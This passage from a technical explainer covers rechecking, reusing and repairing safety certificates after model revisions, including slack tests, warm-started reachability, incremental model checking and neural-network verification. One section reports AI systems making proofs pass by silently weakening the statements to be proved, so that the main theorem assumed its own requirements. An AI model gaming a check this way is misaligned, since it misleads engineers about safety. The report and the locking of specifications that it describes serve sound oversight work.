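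Barrier functions can be much harder to check, because their conditions must hold at every point of a continuous space. In their overview of safety certificate functions, Wang and colleagues warn that calling a function a "certificate" does not imply that it can be verified efficiently. One approach is to test sample states and use limits on how fast the functions change to cover the states in between. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten values per variable, a grid has 1,000 points for three variables and 10 billion for ten. A full check is therefore worth avoiding where possible.

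### The slack test

Suppose a system in state x moves to f(x) when it follows its policy. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, require a barrier function B to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) in every state that is not unsafe, for some constant λ between 0 and 1.

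The signs are the reverse of those for the car's barrier function h, which is positive in safe states. The last condition is the decrease condition, and it has slack s if B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) − s. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for B, which means that B differs by at most L times the distance between any two states. If the revised model predicts a next state f′(x) within ε of f(x), then

B(f′(x)) ≤ B(f(x)) + Lε ≤ λB(x) − s + Lε,

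and the right-hand side is at most λB(x) whenever Lε ≤ s.

The other two conditions don't involve f, so the whole certificate still holds. If L = 2 and s = 0.1, it holds for any revision with ε ≤ 0.05.

Engineers should record s and L when they issue the certificate, since the verifier already uses the expressions that determine them. They should also keep the original model, because ε must measure the total change since the proof. Two successive revisions of 0.03 would each pass a test against the previous model, but together they can change the prediction by 0.06, which is too much.

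A test that uses a single worst-case slack can be too cautious. Suppose engineers proved the car safe with brakes that deliver exactly 6 m/s², using h = d − v²/10. While the car brakes, h rises at a rate of 0.2v. Revising the braking to 5.5 m/s² lowers this rate to 0.1v, so h still rises and the certificate holds. But between 1 and 20 m/s, the smallest slack is 0.2 and the greatest sensitivity of h to speed is 4. The simple test compares 4 × 0.5 = 2 with 0.2 and fails, because it combines the slack at 1 m/s with the sensitivity at 20 m/s. Recording both numbers separately for several speed ranges makes the test less cautious.

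The test also treats all errors as harmful, although stronger brakes only help the car. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) instead uses a signed measure called the *barrier shortfall*, which is h at the predicted next state minus h at the true next state. It is negative when the system turns out safer than predicted. The shortfall at one state also limits the shortfall at nearby states. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant 2, and the predicted and true next states each change by at most 1 per unit change in the current state. Then the shortfalls at two states 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.04 under the same control input and disturbance.

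A certificate with too little slack may still support a weaker guarantee. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, study barriers that may fall towards zero no faster than α times their current value. If the model's error is at most ε, the barrier can drop at most Lε/α below zero. With L = 2, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the maximum drop is 0.2. A safety buffer of this size can make up for the error, but engineers must then verify the barrier condition again at the new boundary.

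Mootz and colleagues also construct a system that becomes unsafe although its model has no measurable error. The model tracks one state variable and ignores a second, which never affects the first but grows without limit and eventually causes harm. Comparing predictions of the tracked variable would give ε = 0. The slack test is therefore valid only if ε covers error in every variable that matters for safety.

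### Rechecking only what changed

If the slack test fails, the engineer can look for the parts of the proof that depend on the revision. The three barrier conditions make this easy for some changes:

| Revision | Condition to recheck | States to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| A new obstacle appears | B(x) > 0 | those inside the new obstacle |
| The system may start from new states | B(x) ≤ 0 | the new starting states |
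| The dynamics change in one region | B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) | those in that region |

The decrease condition applies to every state that isn't unsafe. The new obstacle in the first row only makes some of those states unsafe, so it can't break the condition. Lv and colleagues use this kind of locality to confine repairs to the area around a new obstacle.

Larger proofs need *dependency tracking*. For each step, the proof tool records which assumptions, definitions and earlier results the step uses. After a revision, the engineer marks everything that changed, then keeps marking steps that use a marked item until there are none left to mark. The unmarked steps remain valid.

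For example, the car's proof assumed zero reaction time. If a revision adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 m at 20 m/s before it starts to brake. The argument that h never falls during braking doesn't depend on reaction time, so the engineer only has to confirm that h is at least zero when braking starts. With 43 m left, h is 3 m, so the car is still safe.

An outdated assumption can spread to many parts of a proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer uses. The old proof assumed that older objects in memory never point to younger ones. This became false when the developers allowed programs to change existing objects. By then, the assumption had spread from the collector's main condition to its loop invariant and then to the conditions for each collection step. The proof assistant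 accepted the new main theorem on 29 April 2026, even though the C program's specification still contained the false assumption. An audit found it two days later.

### Contracts between components

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For example, the car's braking system might guarantee a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² on the assumption that the brakes stay below a certain temperature. The controller's proof uses this guarantee without referring to the brakes' design. If a new brake model still supports 5 m/s² under the same assumption, the engineer rechecks only the braking system. If it supports only 4.5 m/s², the engineer must also recheck every proof that used the old guarantee.

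*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a safety proof for two connected water tanks into three results. First, sampling the water levels doesn't change them. Second, the controller also leaves them unchanged and sets the pump so that a certain condition holds. Third, under that condition and further assumptions about the flow, the levels stay within bounds until the next sample. Together these results cover one control cycle, and induction extends them to any number of cycles. A revised flow equation mainly affects the third result.

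Feedback can spread the effect of a local change. Suppose the error in each of two components is at most 1 plus 0.9 times the error in the other. Both errors are then at most 10. If a revision raises one factor from 0.9 to 1, the bounds rise to 20 and 19. If it raises that factor to 1.2, there is no finite bound. An engineer who checked only the revised component would see a moderate change and miss its effect on the loop.

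Circular contracts need particular care because a revision that breaks either guarantee removes the support for both. For example, the controller may be guaranteed to keep the brakes cool if they deliver 5 m/s², while the brakes are guaranteed to deliver 5 m/s² if they stay cool. This argument is valid if both guarantees hold at the start and each one for the next time step relies on the other only up to the present.

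Shared variables also connect components that seem separate. Extra load in a car affects braking, steering and tyre wear, so a contract that mentions only braking would miss the other two effects. A clean division between components may not exist. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes members of the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, who found that the interfaces between parts of their proof were "rarely small or stable".

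### Rerunning invariants and proof scripts

When the affected part of a proof is hard to isolate, the engineer can recheck the whole proof. For digital systems, the stored proof is often an *inductive invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The engineer can check it with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for a starting state that violates the invariant, and for a step from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't. If the solver proves that neither exists, and the invariant rules out every unsafe state, the system is safe. After a revision, the engineer substitutes the new transition rules and repeats the searches.

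Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, measured how much time certificate checking adds for circuits. Checking each certificate for a safe circuit required five solver queries. Checking certificates for all 248 problems the winning program solved added 34% to that program's total running time. For the other entrants, the increase ranged from 2% to 66%. In six cases, checking pushed the total time well past the competition's one-hour limit for solving a problem.

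The time needed to check a certificate can depend more on the solver than on the certificate. *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking* (Froleyks, Yu and Biere, 2025) lists a problem that a competition's winning program solved in 0.64 seconds, but an older solver, MiniSat, failed to check the resulting certificate within ten hours. A newer solver, Kissat, checked all 1,492 valid certificates from the competition within that limit. All these checks used the original circuits, so they don't show how often an invariant still holds after a revision.

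Some neural-network certificates can be rechecked with arithmetic alone. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes storing multipliers that combine a set of inequalities into a contradiction. For example, if an unsafe outcome requires v ≥ 25 but the model implies v ≤ 20, adding the two inequalities gives 25 ≤ 20, which is impossible. If a revision raises the model's limit to 22, the same multipliers give 25 ≤ 22, so the certificate still holds. Adding constraints can't invalidate it either. Retraining the network usually will, because the multipliers must make the variables cancel exactly, and new weights usually prevent this. Gokavarapu gives the theory but no measured results.

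A general mathematical proof is stored as a script that a proof assistant can replay. *Event-B Agent* (2026), an AI system that repairs models and proofs, replays every proof after each change to a model so that it doesn't count an invalid proof as a success.

Scripts can also fail for trivial reasons. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), researchers reorganised programs and reran their proofs, many of which language models had written. A predefined edit to a single identifier repaired 109 of the 139 failed proofs on which they tried it. Automated solvers have a similar weakness. According to Donaldson, renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out, and Amazon Web Services found that this instability hindered its use of one verification tool.

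### What it costs to maintain a large proof

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Donaldson cites the team's report that adding one feature, reply capabilities, required about a person-year of re-verification. Experiences like this support the 1979 objection by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that real programs keep changing, and that there is no reason to expect verifying a modified program to be easier than verifying the original.

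AI systems have since greatly reduced the effort this work takes. After the garbage collector's old assumption became false, Wang used OpenAI's Codex to update the proof. The work took 12 days in April and May 2026, with 59.3 hours of active use and 415 human prompts, and added about 13,000 lines. Codex proposed the new invariant, which requires the collector to keep a record of every pointer from an older object to a younger one, and Wang decided whether it expressed the right property. The effort isn't directly comparable to the person-year for seL4, because the change was different and people had already done substantial groundwork.

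Small updates can need very little supervision. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), researchers told an AI agent that they had improved a definition, and it correctly updated the definition and adapted the proof of a lemma that depended on it. AI agents can also maintain very large proofs, such as the 1.6-million-line proof about the xv6 operating system described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Many agents work on that proof in parallel, and an automatic process continuously checks all of it. The researchers monitor the checking time because slower checks delay every later change.

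The main risk is that an AI system makes a proof pass by changing the statement to be proved. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, found that a language model sometimes silently changed statements to make them easier to prove. She considered this the most concerning behaviour she observed.

In the water-tank project, Woodcock and colleagues used ChatGPT to help complete ten unfinished proofs, and Isabelle accepted the result. An audit against the original plan found material changes in 16 of 100 declarations. Some were legitimate, such as supplying a missing definition. But the main theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove. Another change allowed water to reach the top of a tank, which the original specification had counted as unsafe.

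They then redid the work with a tool called CAPRI, which accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and the edits stay within permitted parts of the files. This completed all ten proofs. The remaining gap is that nobody has proved that every run of the modelled system meets the assumptions of the final theorem. A tool like CAPRI is particularly useful after a model revision because some definitions have to change, which makes an unwanted change easier to miss. The operator should approve the new definitions first, then lock them and the safety specification while the AI system works on the proof.

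### Rechecking one model when the proof covered a set

A recheck can wrongly pass if the original proof covered a set of models but the engineer tests only the new best estimate. Suppose a barrier function has L = 2 and a slack of 0.1 for the best estimate, and the proof covered every model within 0.03 of that estimate. New data then moves the best estimate by 0.04, and the uncertainty around it is still 0.03. The new best estimate passes the slack test because 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, which is less than 0.1. But the true model may now be 0.07 from the old estimate, and it would then fail the test because 2 × 0.07 = 0.14.

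The same mistake can happen with probabilities. The robot's bound of 0.01 passed the check for p = 0.95 and q = 0.009. If the data allow p to be as low as 0.93 and q as high as 0.012, the left side of the condition rises to 0.01258 and the check fails. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues apply to one exact model, so for an interval Markov decision process the check must use the worst permitted probabilities in each state.

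### What a failed recheck means

If the slack test fails, the engineer should try the more exact checks. If a full recheck finds a state where the revised model violates a condition, the old certificate no longer holds, but the system may still be safe. For example, the earlier car with brakes of 4.5 m/s² violates the condition that h must not fall below zero when it is moving at 20 m/s with 40 m of clear road. But if it starts braking from 20 m/s with 45 m left, it never reaches that state.

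If the system can reach the violating state and the revised model then predicts harm, the engineer has found a real danger. If the system can't reach it, a different certificate may succeed, so the engineer can repair the old certificate or try to prove safety again using earlier computations. A timeout or a broken script doesn't produce a violating state, so it isn't evidence of danger, but it leaves the certificate in doubt.

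## Reusing earlier verification work to prove safety again

When the old certificate fails its recheck, an engineer can run the verifier again from the beginning, but this may take hours and repeat much of the earlier computation. Incremental re-verification saves time by reusing parts of that work. It also helps when the old certificate still holds but the engineer wants to widen its certified range.

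A verifier can reuse the results of an old computation as guesses or as facts. Guesses help it choose where to start or what to try first, and a bad one only wastes time because the verifier still checks everything the proof needs. If it uses a result as a fact to skip part of the proof, that result has to be true under the revised model. Suppose the car's old proof treated speeds above and below 10 m/s separately and showed that the car stops within 40 m from 20 m/s. If the brakes turn out to deliver only 4 m/s², splitting the speeds at 10 m/s may still help, but the car now needs 50 m to stop, so a new proof that reused the 40 m figure would be wrong.

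### Starting from the old safe set

A computer can find the safety value function V, the worst future margin from each state, by making repeated passes over a grid of states. It first sets the value of each state x to l(x), the current distance from a violation. In each pass, it replaces that value with the smaller of l(x) and the value of the state one short time step ahead, assuming the best action and the worst error. The values fall as the passes account for dangers further ahead, and the computer stops when the values no longer change.

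A *warm start* begins the calculation from the old V instead of l. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that, whatever the starting values, the final values are never higher than the true ones, so a dangerous state never appears safe. They also prove that the final values are exact, up to the accuracy of the grid, if no starting value is below the true new value.

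Stronger wind, weaker brakes or a new obstacle can only lower the true values. The old V is then at least as high as the new true values everywhere, so a warm start gives the exact answer. If the revision can raise the true values, the old V may be too low, and the calculation can get stuck. Suppose a drone can hover at three places, 1, 2 and 3 m from an obstacle, or move between neighbouring places. The true values are 1, 2 and 3. If the calculation starts with −1 everywhere, every pass gives −1 again because every place the drone can reach has that value. No place is then classed as safe, which is conservative but useless. If the third place instead starts with its correct value of 3, the second place rises to 2 in the first pass and the first place rises to 1 in the next.

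A calculation that starts with values that are too low therefore still arrives at the correct ones if the system can safely reach a state where the starting value is already right. For example, suppose the car's brakes turn out to deliver 6 m/s² instead of 5. The old V, d − v²/10, is too low at every speed except zero. The car can reach zero speed by braking, so the calculation arrives at the correct value, d − v²/12.

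Engineers can also avoid the problem by storing the value function for mild conditions, such as a drone in still air. Its values are at least as high as those for any range of winds that includes still air, so starting from it gives the exact answer for every such range. Another remedy is a discount factor, which gradually removes the influence of the starting values but can be slow. In the 2019 paper's examples, a warm start was 1.6 times faster than the standard calculation and 6.2 times faster than an untuned discounted one.

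### A quadcopter with ten state variables

Two years later, Herbert and colleagues combined warm starts with two other ways to save time. Their quadcopter model has ten state variables: position and speed along three axes, and tilt and rate of tilt in two directions. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has almost 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of 0.001 seconds per point, the calculation would take about three million years.

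They first split the model into three parts, one for each axis. The two horizontal parts have four variables each, and the vertical part has two. Each horizontal part then needs only about six million grid points. Because the quadcopter stays close to level, no part's motion depends on another's, so the split is exact. The safety limits were also separate for each axis, whereas a diagonal wall would have linked the two horizontal parts.

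They then changed the bound on the wind and measured how long it took to update the safe set on a 2015 laptop:

| Method | Time to update |
|---|---|
| Splitting the model | 11,288 s (3.1 hours) |
| Splitting and a warm start | 1,327 s (22 minutes) |
| Splitting, a warm start and coarse grids | 123 s (2 minutes) |

The last method solves the problem on a coarser grid, then starts from that result when solving it on the full grid. The coarse solution can be too low in places, so in general the method guarantees only a conservative answer.

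Much of the speedup comes from coarse grids rather than from reusing an old solution. Herbert and colleagues had nothing to reuse when they calculated the first safe set, yet coarse grids cut the time for each horizontal part from more than 5,600 seconds to about 145. With coarse grids, the whole first calculation took 291 seconds and the update took 123, so reusing the old safe set made the calculation only about 2.4 times faster. This comparison is rough because the two calculations used different wind bounds.

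The average of 3.4 minutes (206.6 seconds) mentioned earlier comes from a simulated flight in which wind started to blow in one corner of the room. It is longer than the 123 seconds in the table, probably because the same computer was also running the simulation.

They also repeated the earlier fan experiment in simulation, using the model with only height and vertical speed. A warm start updated the safe set in 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds from scratch. When the wind hadn't changed, the times were 0.13 and 2.60 seconds. The faster update barely helped the drone in the wind test, because most of the delay came from collecting data and learning the new wind model. The update showed that the fan was blowing the drone away from the floor, so the drone could safely fly lower again. Because this revision made some states safe again, the theorem about exact answers is not guaranteed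 to apply to it, but the conservative guarantee does apply.

Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, extend warm starts to barrier functions designed by hand or learned from data. They prove that each pass gives a function at least as safe as the one before, so a robot can use each new version while the calculation runs. The robot stays safe throughout if the original function is valid but too cautious, but if a model revision has made that function invalid, the robot has no full guarantee until the calculation finishes.

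Papers on warm starts, which use an earlier solution as the starting point, typically consider models with at most six state variables and report that memory is a tighter limit than computing speed. With 50 points per variable and eight bytes per value, a grid for six variables needs 125 gigabytes, and one for seven needs more than six terabytes. A warm start reduces the number of passes over the grid but not its size.

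### Recomputing only the affected parts of a decision model

In a Markov decision process, the probability of a fault from a given state depends only on that state and the states reachable from it. The verifier can therefore divide the model into *strongly connected components*, each a group of states that can all reach one another, made as large as possible. A process that leaves a component can't return to it, so the verifier can solve the last components first and work backwards.

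*Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, 2011) presents a method that stores the result for every state and, after a revision, recomputes only the components that contain a changed probability or can lead to one. For example, suppose a robot has to pick up an object, carry it and hand it over, repeating each task until the task succeeds or causes a fault. Each task has a 1% chance of ending in a fault, so the chance of a fault is 1% from the start of the handover, 1.99% from the start of carrying and 2.97% from the start of picking up. If a revision raises the fault probability for picking up to 2%, the results for the other two tasks still hold, and the new total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0199, or about 3.95%. If the handover had changed instead, the verifier would have had to recompute all three results.

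The verifier can sometimes stop sooner. If a component's own probabilities and the results for the states that follow it haven't changed, its old results still hold. If only the results for those states have changed, each by less than ε, the component's results have also changed by less than ε, because they are weighted averages of what follows. The verifier can then keep the old results but should add ε to the risk stated in the certificate. As with the slack test, small changes can add up over several revisions, so the verifier should compare the new results for those states with the ones it used when it last computed the component.

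Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on models of three network protocols. They picked three states at random and changed the probabilities of the transitions out of them. The table compares two component-by-component calculations, one done from scratch and one that reuses old results.

| Model | States | Fresh calculation | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning network addresses | 2,288,771 | 191 s | 24.2 s |
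| Reaching agreement, three processes | 1,418,545 | 16.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Reaching agreement, two processes | 32,486 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 16.4 s | 0.9 s |

Reuse saved nothing in the third row, presumably because most of the work was in components that the changes affected. A robot that returns to its charger after every task could have the same problem. If almost every state can eventually reach every other, the model is one large component, and any change requires recomputing all of it. Dastranj, Alidoost Nia and Kargahi suggest choosing the acceptable policy that divides the model most usefully (*Finding the Best Partitioning Policy for Efficient Verification of Autonomous Systems*, 2021). They report the sizes of the resulting components for a solar-powered sensor network, but no verification times.

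The method also assumes that the same transitions remain possible. If engineers discover that the robot can get stuck, the components themselves may change. In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2012) handle such revisions by reusing the old worst-case choices, which made a fault most likely, instead of stored results. They start from those choices wherever the same options still exist and improve them from there. This roughly halved the verification time in the best case and saved nothing in some others. They also rebuilt only the affected parts of the model, which in the best case was about ten times faster than rebuilding all of it.

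During online learning, a new batch of data may change every interval in an interval Markov decision process at once, leaving no component strictly unchanged. By the inclusion rule, the old upper bound on a component's risk still holds if its new intervals all lie inside the old ones and the risks in the states that follow it haven't risen. The verifier needs to recompute only where an interval now extends beyond its old limits or a later risk has risen.

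Reusing earlier results can also carry over their errors. A common method for calculating fault probabilities starts from zero and stops when a pass changes no result by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.000001. Suppose that on each attempt a robot succeeds with a probability of 0.0000001, causes a fault with the same probability, and otherwise tries again. The probability that it eventually causes a fault is 50%, but the method stops after the first pass with an estimate of 0.0000001 because the change is so small. The one-pass check from the previous section would detect this error. Engineers should run it on the combined old and new results before issuing a certificate.

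### How a verifier splits a neural network into cases

Most verifiers that can settle every question about a neural network use a method called *branch and bound*. It works well for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Once the verifier assumes which case applies to a neuron, that neuron is linear and easy to analyse.

Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) − x, and an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative for x between −1 and 1. In the bounding step, a simple verifier might consider only the range of each term. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and x between −1 and 1, so the verifier can conclude only that y is at least −1. That bound is too weak to prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least zero, y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, y = −x, which is positive. Neither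 case gives a negative y, so the property holds. A larger network may need many splits, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

The verifier can record its splits as a tree, with the original question at the root and the final cases at the leaves. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN that reuses this tree after the network's weights change. IVAN starts with the old final cases and checks each one with the new weights. If a check is inconclusive, it splits that case further.

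Suppose the updated network computes y = 1.1 ReLU(x) − x. The old cases give 0.1x for x ≥ 0 and −x for x < 0, so both pass again, and the verifier skips the original unsplit question. If the update gives y = 0.9 ReLU(x) − x instead, the case x ≥ 0 gives −0.1x, and the verifier finds a violation at x = 1. The verifier uses the old tree only as a guess about how to divide the problem. This is sound because the cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and the verifier must prove each case again.

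IVAN also drops splits that did little to improve the old bounds and prioritizes those that worked well. In the paper's small example, a fresh proof takes nine bounding steps, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the shortened tree takes three.

### How much reusing the search tree saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons and on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. The main updates rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits, which makes a network smaller and faster. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch for the image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 by replacing a tree of 345 nodes with one of 28. Its overhead made proofs that were already easy slightly slower. The gains were smaller for rounding to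 8 bits, which changes the weights more than rounding to 16.

They also changed every weight at random to find out when the method stops helping. A speedup below 1 means the fresh proof was faster.

| Random change to each weight | Speedup across five image classifiers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

After a large change, the old splits may no longer be useful, but the verifier still has to check all the cases they created. According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% test changes a network more than typical fine-tuning does. Reusing splits may therefore help after a small update to a world model, but may not help after a revision that follows a major surprise.

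If only the last layer changes, engineers can calculate in advance how large a change the old tree still works for. Suppose the property is that one output never becomes negative. The largest permitted weight change is the smallest margin in any final case divided by the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer. The sizes of the change and the signal are each the square root of the sum of their squared entries. For example, with a margin of 0.5 and a signal of size 10, the old cases suffice for any weight change up to 0.05. This resembles the slack test, and engineers can store the margin and signal size with the certificate.

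### Learned conflicts and cached certificates

A verifier can also store combinations of neuron states it has ruled out. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues call such a combination a *conflict* in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). For example, once the verifier has shown that no violation exists when neuron A is on and neuron B is off, it can skip every later case that includes this combination.

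A conflict is a fact, so reusing it requires stricter conditions than reusing a search tree. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict still holds if the network is the same and the new question is narrower, meaning that it allows no new inputs and counts no new outputs as violations. In the example above, the verifier ruled out a violation of y = ReLU(x) − x for x between 0 and 1. That remains true if the engineer asks only about x between 0 and 0.5. But if the network changes to 0.9 ReLU(x) − x, the violation occurs in the range that the verifier ruled out. Reusing the conflict would make the verifier skip that range and accept a false proof.

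Conflicts therefore help more when reused within one verification effort than between an old network and a new one. When a question is too hard, the verifier can divide the inputs into smaller regions and reuse conflicts from the failed attempt in each. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on questions from training a neural certificate for a simulated spacecraft-docking system with four state variables, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In another test, they looked for the largest change to an image that couldn't alter a classifier's answer. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

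*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) also reuses splits from earlier questions when answering related ones about a fixed network. Its combined method works on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons, far more than in IVAN's tests. But the questions concern which pixels could change a classifier's answer, so these results don't show that proving safety for a controller of that size is practical.

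Cached certificates can be used to test whether an old conflict still holds after the network changes. Gokavarapu proposes storing each conflict with multipliers that prove it, so a checker can confirm it by arithmetic. As with his other certificates, retraining usually stops the variables from cancelling exactly. The checker can still confirm the conflict if the leftover terms are small and every variable in the new network has known limits. Suppose the old multipliers gave the contradiction 25 ≤ 20, and the new weights add 0.01z to the right-hand side. If z never exceeds 100, the right-hand side is at most 21, and the contradiction still holds.

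Gokavarapu also describes a store of *lemmas*, or proven bounds, that the verifier can use in every case. The verifier may add a lemma only if it holds for all the inputs in question. If the verifier has proved that speed stays at or below 18 m/s in one case and 20 m/s in the only other case, it can store 20 m/s as an upper bound for both. After a revision, it has to check the lemmas again before using them.

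### A revised dynamics network and a retrained policy

When the policy, the dynamics and the barrier function are all neural networks, the engineer has to prove a condition that involves all three. In state x, the policy π chooses an action, the dynamics network g predicts the next state, and the barrier function B gives it a score. With the earlier convention that B is positive in unsafe states, the decrease condition becomes

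B(g(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x).

If engineers revise only the world model g, facts about the policy π alone still hold. For example, the verifier may have proved that π brakes fully in every state with less than 50 m of clear road. Revising g doesn't change what π does in a given state, so the verifier can reuse this result. It can't reuse bounds on the next state or on that state's score, because these depend on g.

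If engineers retrain only π, earlier results about g still hold, but those about π may not. For example, the verifier may have proved that, according to g, full braking at 20 m/s reduces the speed by at least 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. This remains true whichever policy chooses to brake. The verifier can reuse a result about g only if it proved it for all the actions the new policy might take. If it considered only the old policy's actions, it may have to start again. Storing results for each network separately therefore makes later revisions easier, much as the contracts between components do.

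A conflict derived from the combined condition may depend on all three networks, even if it mentions only neurons in π. After g is revised, the verifier should keep a conflict only if its derivation never used g. Likewise, after the certificate B is retrained, the verifier can't reuse conflicts that depend on B.

The dynamics network also needs an error bound. If a revision raises this bound from 0.03 to 0.05, the verifier must check next states that the old proof didn't cover. It can use the old search tree as a starting guess, but old conflicts may no longer hold, even those that didn't depend on the weights of g.

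IVAN's results are more informative about policies than about dynamics networks, because the collision-avoidance networks are policies and none of the reported speedups come from revising a learned dynamics network inside a control loop. Reusing the search tree is sound for a revised dynamics network if its structure stays the same, but how fast this would be is unknown. Engineers can keep an old policy if the retrained one is hard to verify, but keeping the old network doesn't help when the data have contradicted a dynamics network.

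### When a fresh start is better

The methods differ in what they store and in how they can disappoint:

| Method | What it stores | Why reuse is sound | When a fresh start is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-started reachability | A value for each grid point | Any start gives exact or conservative values | The model has improved and the calculation gets stuck |
| Incremental model checking | A result for each state, and the components | Unaffected components can't lead to a changed transition | The revision affects almost every component |
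| Search-tree reuse | The final cases of the old proof | The cases cover all inputs, and the verifier proves each again | The weights have changed a lot, or the proof is easy |
| Conflict reuse | Combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out | The network is the same and the question is narrower | The verifier finds few conflicts, or the network has changed |

It is often hard to predict which approach will be faster. In one of Elsaleh and colleagues' tests, only 70 of 1,000 inputs produced any conflicts to reuse. Even for those, the ordinary method was sometimes slightly ahead during the first 20 seconds.

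An engineer with enough computing power can run a fresh proof and an incremental one at the same time and stop when either succeeds. This at most doubles the computation and limits the delay from guessing wrong about which is faster. For example, at a speedup of 0.57, reuse takes about 1.75 times as long as a fresh proof, but an engineer running both gets the result when the fresh proof finishes. For reachability, the engineer may want to let the fresh calculation finish even if the warm start ends first, because the fresh one may prove that a larger region is safe.

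## Repairing the certificate or the controller when the old proof fails

A model revision can leave an engineer with a certificate that no longer holds, and sometimes with a policy that is no longer safe. Small repairs usually take less time and leave less to check afterwards, so the engineer should try them before larger ones:

| Repair | What it leaves unchanged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a lower guaranteed probability | The policy and the certificate function | A robot's guarantee falls from 88% to 70% |
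| Replace the certificate | The policy | The car's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s², and d − v²/9 replaces d − v²/10 |
| Change the certificate and policy in one region | Everything outside the region | A vehicle steers around a new obstacle |
| Change the model, controller and proof together | The safety specification | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², and the car starts braking at 50 m instead of 45 m |
| Restrict the task | The safety specification | The car obeys a lower speed limit |

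The car with brakes of 4.5 m/s² was already safe, but the old barrier function couldn't be used to prove it. The new one, d − v²/9, never falls during full braking, and it starts at about 0.6 m when the car is at 20 m/s with 45 m of clear road. This proves the car is safe without changing how it drives.

### Keeping the policy and lowering the guarantee

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) considers a warehouse robot with a certificate that it has at least an 88% chance of getting from one room to the next without hitting a wall. Then someone spills water in a nearby room, and nobody knows how the robot will move on the wet floor.

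The certificate is a function C of the robot's position. It is at most 1 where the robot starts and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, where ρ is the guaranteed probability. C falls on average at every step until the robot reaches its target or C reaches 1/(1 − ρ). As in the betting argument, the chance that C ever reaches a value c is at most 1/c. With ρ = 0.88, C is at least 8.3 at the walls, so the robot has at most a 12% chance of hitting one.

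Let m be the lowest value of C on the wet floor. The robot reaches the wet floor with probability at most 1/m, and in the worst case it gets stuck there. The new guarantee is therefore the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m. If m is 3.33, the guarantee drops to 70%. If m is 20, 1 − 1/m is 95%, so the original 88% still holds. If m is below 1, the certificate gives no guarantee. Lutz and colleagues prove that the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m is the highest guarantee the same policy and certificate can give without more information about the wet floor.

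A robot with a certified policy for each pair of neighbouring rooms can also take another route. In one example, the guarantee for the usual route fell to zero, while a detour had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 34%. Across seven possible locations for the change, the guarantee for the best route averaged 38%. Refining the old certificates raised this to 42%, while training new ones from scratch gave only 20%. The calculation took about a thousandth as long as training new certificates.

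This repair is useful only if the specification allows the lower number, and few safety specifications would allow 34%. It is still a sensible first step because it is fast, and if the result is poor, the engineer knows that a larger repair is necessary.

### A local certificate around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues repair a neural barrier function after a new obstacle appears. Their method is meant for vehicles in mines, where most of the surroundings stay the same for a long time, with occasional permanent changes.

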